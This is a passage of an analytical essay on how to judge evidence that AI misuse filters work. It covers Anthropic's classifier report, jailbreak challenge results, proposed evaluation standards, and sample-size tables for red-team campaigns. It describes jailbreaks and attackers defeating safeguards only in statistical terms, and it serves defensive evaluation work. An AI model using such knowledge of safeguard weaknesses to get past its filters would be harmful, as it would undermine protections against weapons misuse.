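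The case is most useful for showing how a test result could affect a decision. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that helped write the case, argues that developers need thresholds on measured effectiveness for each level of risk. If the time the red team needs fell from 60 days to 20, a threshold could oblige the developer to act, whereas people could otherwise dispute what the fall meant.

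### Anthropic's case for its own classifiers

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) was written for the release of models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It claims that the safeguards meet a standard in Anthropic's own policy, which requires robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic interprets this as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths to harm. It sets no numerical target because, it argues, nobody can yet base an estimate of the risk on real-world statistics.

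The evidence includes the public challenge of February 2025. The four people who got through all eight questions needed 50 hours on average, and none took less than about 33. Anthropic points out that these results came from earlier classifiers. The ones it planned to release were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to defeat.

To connect the old results with the new system, Anthropic tested the old and new systems on a set of attacks that had worked against an early version. The old system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, stopped 93.1% of the set, and the release candidate stopped 98.3%. This is good evidence that the new classifiers handle known attacks better, but it can't show how long someone would need to find a new attack.

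The release candidate also stopped 99.7% of 10,000 prompts made by applying known attack methods to 25 biology questions. If the prompts were independent, the miss rate would be at most about 0.4%. But even if none of the 25 questions had got through, up to 11% of similar questions could have a weakness. On WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, the classifiers stopped only 64.6%. Anthropic did not expect 100%, since the makers of WMDP deliberately left out the most dangerous material. Neither test measures how often the classifiers miss requests from people trying to build a weapon.

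Anthropic also measured how well it could repair the classifiers. It trained them on variations of attacks from the first half of an earlier test, then tried them on attacks from the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the rate of false blocks on one set of difficult science questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although releasing it could take days.

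The case then depends on Anthropic's forecast that strong, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which means at most 37 to 73 days a year. The share of days depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long they last. One a month would give 10% if each lasted three days, or 30% if each lasted nine. Anthropic's tests cover only part of the repair time, and the company relied on judgement to estimate how often jailbreaks become public and how quickly it notices them. Anthropic could later check the forecast by publishing the dates on which each known jailbreak appeared and stopped working.

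A forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, calls the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI decent but "not a full valid safety case". That seems a fair description of Anthropic's report, which states its assumptions openly but doesn't let readers calculate how wrong those assumptions would have to be to change the conclusion. Anthropic also planned to keep an inventory of where its models ran and check that the safeguards were consistent, but the classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms until April 2026. The last row of Clymer and colleagues' case, that the safeguards will stay in place, therefore needs evidence from the live system as well as a written policy.

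### Which proposed standards set a number

The UK AI Security Institute sets out five steps for developers in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient, with outsiders gathering or reviewing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim.

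These steps describe a process but don't set a pass mark. Developers can take the requirement in the first step from their own safety policies, so two companies could follow the same process and meet very different requirements. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have published such policies. UK AISI gives the example that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. If this is read literally, a single successful attack would show that the safeguards don't meet the requirement, and no finite number of tests could show that they do. A developer would do better to state how often attacks may succeed or how many resources they must require.

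The research organisation GovAI makes seven recommendations in GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026). Developers should:

- report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, together with false-block rates;
- report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do when they succeed;
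- assess each major way of offering a model separately, since the safeguards may differ;
- specify how requirements tighten as the model gives more help with biology;
- report how new findings change the assessment;
- give vetted researchers access to restricted abilities;
- add other oversight wherever they relax restrictions for those researchers.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine the results, but its summary gives no pass mark. GovAI's third recommendation would have required a separate assessment of Anthropic's contractor platforms if Anthropic had counted them as a major deployment.

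Only FAR.AI's Minimal Standard has a numerical threshold. The standard requires that no known or easily found attack of certain listed types can reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The threshold comes from the test method, which uses FAR.AI's 75% cut-off for a universal jailbreak, so an attack that works on 53 of a field's 72 requests doesn't count. It is unclear whether an attack that works on exactly 54 counts, because Timm and colleagues write "greater than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another. More importantly, a model could meet the standard even if dozens of attacks each worked on half of the requests. FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that passing does not certify a model as secure.

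The European Union's voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), calls for safeguards, such as input and output filters, that are robust to attacks such as jailbreaking. Developers define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The chapter sets no maximum miss rate or minimum number of tests, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a minimum standard of practice.

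There are reasons for this reluctance to set numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body, recommends no particular combination of safeguards because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. An acceptable miss rate also depends on the harm, so a single figure for insults and weapons would be wrong for at least one of them. But if a process sets no number, it is hard for a filter to fail it. A developer can combine the two approaches by following UK AISI's steps and publishing its own number in the first one, before any tests begin.

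### What developers report

Readers can check a claim against a number only if developers publish the counts of harmful outcomes and tests. Kaur reviewed nine documents about AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result gave both counts exactly, presumably the 4 of 328 prompts in the Claude 2 model card. No result came with the information about related prompts needed to interpret it. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover anything published in the past year and a half.

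Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for reporting a test that found no harm. The main ones are:

- the kind of harm and the method of testing;
- the trial unit, the number of trials and the number of failures;
- the number of responses per prompt and the correlation within families of prompts;
- the upper confidence bound, with and without an adjustment for that correlation;
- the attackers' success rates against systems known to be unsafe and systems known to be acceptable;
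- how the test inputs differ from those in use, and how well the results carry over to new kinds of attack;
- the strongest claim that the test supports.

Kaur writes that completing the template mostly means reporting what developers already know. That is true of the counts, but many developers would need to run new testing campaigns to measure the two success rates. Outside testers such as SecureBio, which follows a standard called AEF-1, could help. SecureBio asks developers for a version close to the one they will release and another without safety filters. The unfiltered version could serve as a positive control.

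A filter's developer should also report the false-block rate, the grader's error rates, and the version, threshold and routes tested. In a related field, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 experts on *STREAM*, a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, so agreement on such a list is feasible.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table gives the evidence needed for each of the three meanings of "the filter works". The targets of 1% and 5% are examples, and a developer should choose its own according to the harm.

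| Claim | Tests | Sample size | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses at most 1% of forbidden requests in ordinary traffic | Forbidden requests sampled from live traffic with known probabilities, found without relying on the filter alone | 299 independent requests with no misses, or 473 with one | A second detector that works differently; known forbidden requests sent by every route |
| It misses at most 1% of each kind | A separate random sample for every kind, language and channel in the claim, including altered versions | 299 with no misses for each; for thirteen kinds at once, 554 for each | A planted fault in each group that the release rule must reject |
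| An attacker like those tested has at most a 5% chance of defeating it | Separate campaigns by people and automated systems, with time to adapt | 59 failed campaigns | The same attackers against an unguarded model and against a filter with a hidden planted fault |

All three claims also need a limit on false blocks, measured on permitted traffic. The sample sizes assume a simple random sample, and a weighted sample of live traffic usually needs to be larger. Two filters used together also need to be tested together.

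In a hypothetical example, a developer writes in a summary, "Our two filters miss one dangerous request in 40,000 and have resisted ten expert attackers." The supporting file contains five results.

| Evidence | How the developer reads it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The first filter blocked 2,400 forbidden prompts, made from 600 ideas in four wordings each | Misses at most 0.125% | Misses at most 0.5%, counting each idea once |
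| The second filter's supplier reports a 2% miss rate on other prompts | Multiplies the rates to get 0.0025%, or one in 40,000 | Nothing more about the pair |
| Ten people attacked for 20 hours each and failed; four of them shared notes | The system resists experts | Seven campaigns, so a similar attacker's chance of success is at most 35% |
| Reviewers found no misses in 1,000 exchanges that the filters had passed | No misses in use | Almost nothing, since forbidden requests are rare |
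| The pair blocked 3 of 3,000 permitted requests drawn at random from traffic | A false-block rate of 0.1% | A false-block rate of at most 0.26% |

The developer's staff wrote all 600 ideas in English, 120 on each of five topics, and typed them into the app. The strongest claim the file supports is therefore: "For typed English requests of the kind our staff wrote, spread evenly over five topics, the tested system misses at most 0.5%. It blocks at most 0.26% of permitted requests." Each limit holds with 95% confidence. The miss rate on any one topic could be as high as 2.5%, and a claim about all five topics at once would have to allow up to 3.8% on each.

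The file doesn't support a claim about ordinary traffic, because nobody compared the staff's ideas with what users send. It also doesn't support a claim that the system resists attack, because a 35% chance of success is too high and, without a control, nobody knows whether these ten people could have broken a bad filter.

Some improvements would take little work. Testing another 179 ideas on each topic would lower each topic's bound to 1% if the filter blocked them all. Running the existing prompts through the second filter would show whether it works on them at all. It wouldn't show how well the second filter backs up the first, because the first missed none of those prompts, so the developer also needs requests that the first filter misses. Supporting "one in 40,000" directly would take about 120,000 independent ideas, so the developer should withdraw that figure.

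### Whether strict criteria delay useful filters

A developer could object that these requirements would keep useful filters out of service. Anthropic's first classifiers stopped most computer-generated attacks, and they were useful long before anyone could put a tight bound on the attacks they missed. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations with too many cautious assumptions can "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Anthropic also rejects reading its policy as demanding perfect safeguards, partly because pursuing perfection could take effort away from other ways of reducing risk.

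The criteria apply to the claim, so a developer can narrow the claim instead of delaying the filter. Blocking 29 independent forbidden requests in a row supports the claim that the filter misses at most 10% of requests of that kind. If a company is going to offer the model anyway, that result and a low false-block rate are a good enough reason to switch the filter on. The company can claim only what those results support and publish stronger claims as the evidence grows.

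If a model would be too dangerous to release without a filter, narrowing the claim about the filter doesn't help. The release depends on how well the filter resists attack, and a claim that covers only typed English requests doesn't establish that. The developer has to collect the missing evidence or make the release depend less on the filter, for example by offering the model only to vetted users or removing the dangerous ability. Any delay results from not yet knowing whether the filter is good enough, and lowering the criteria would only hide that uncertainty.
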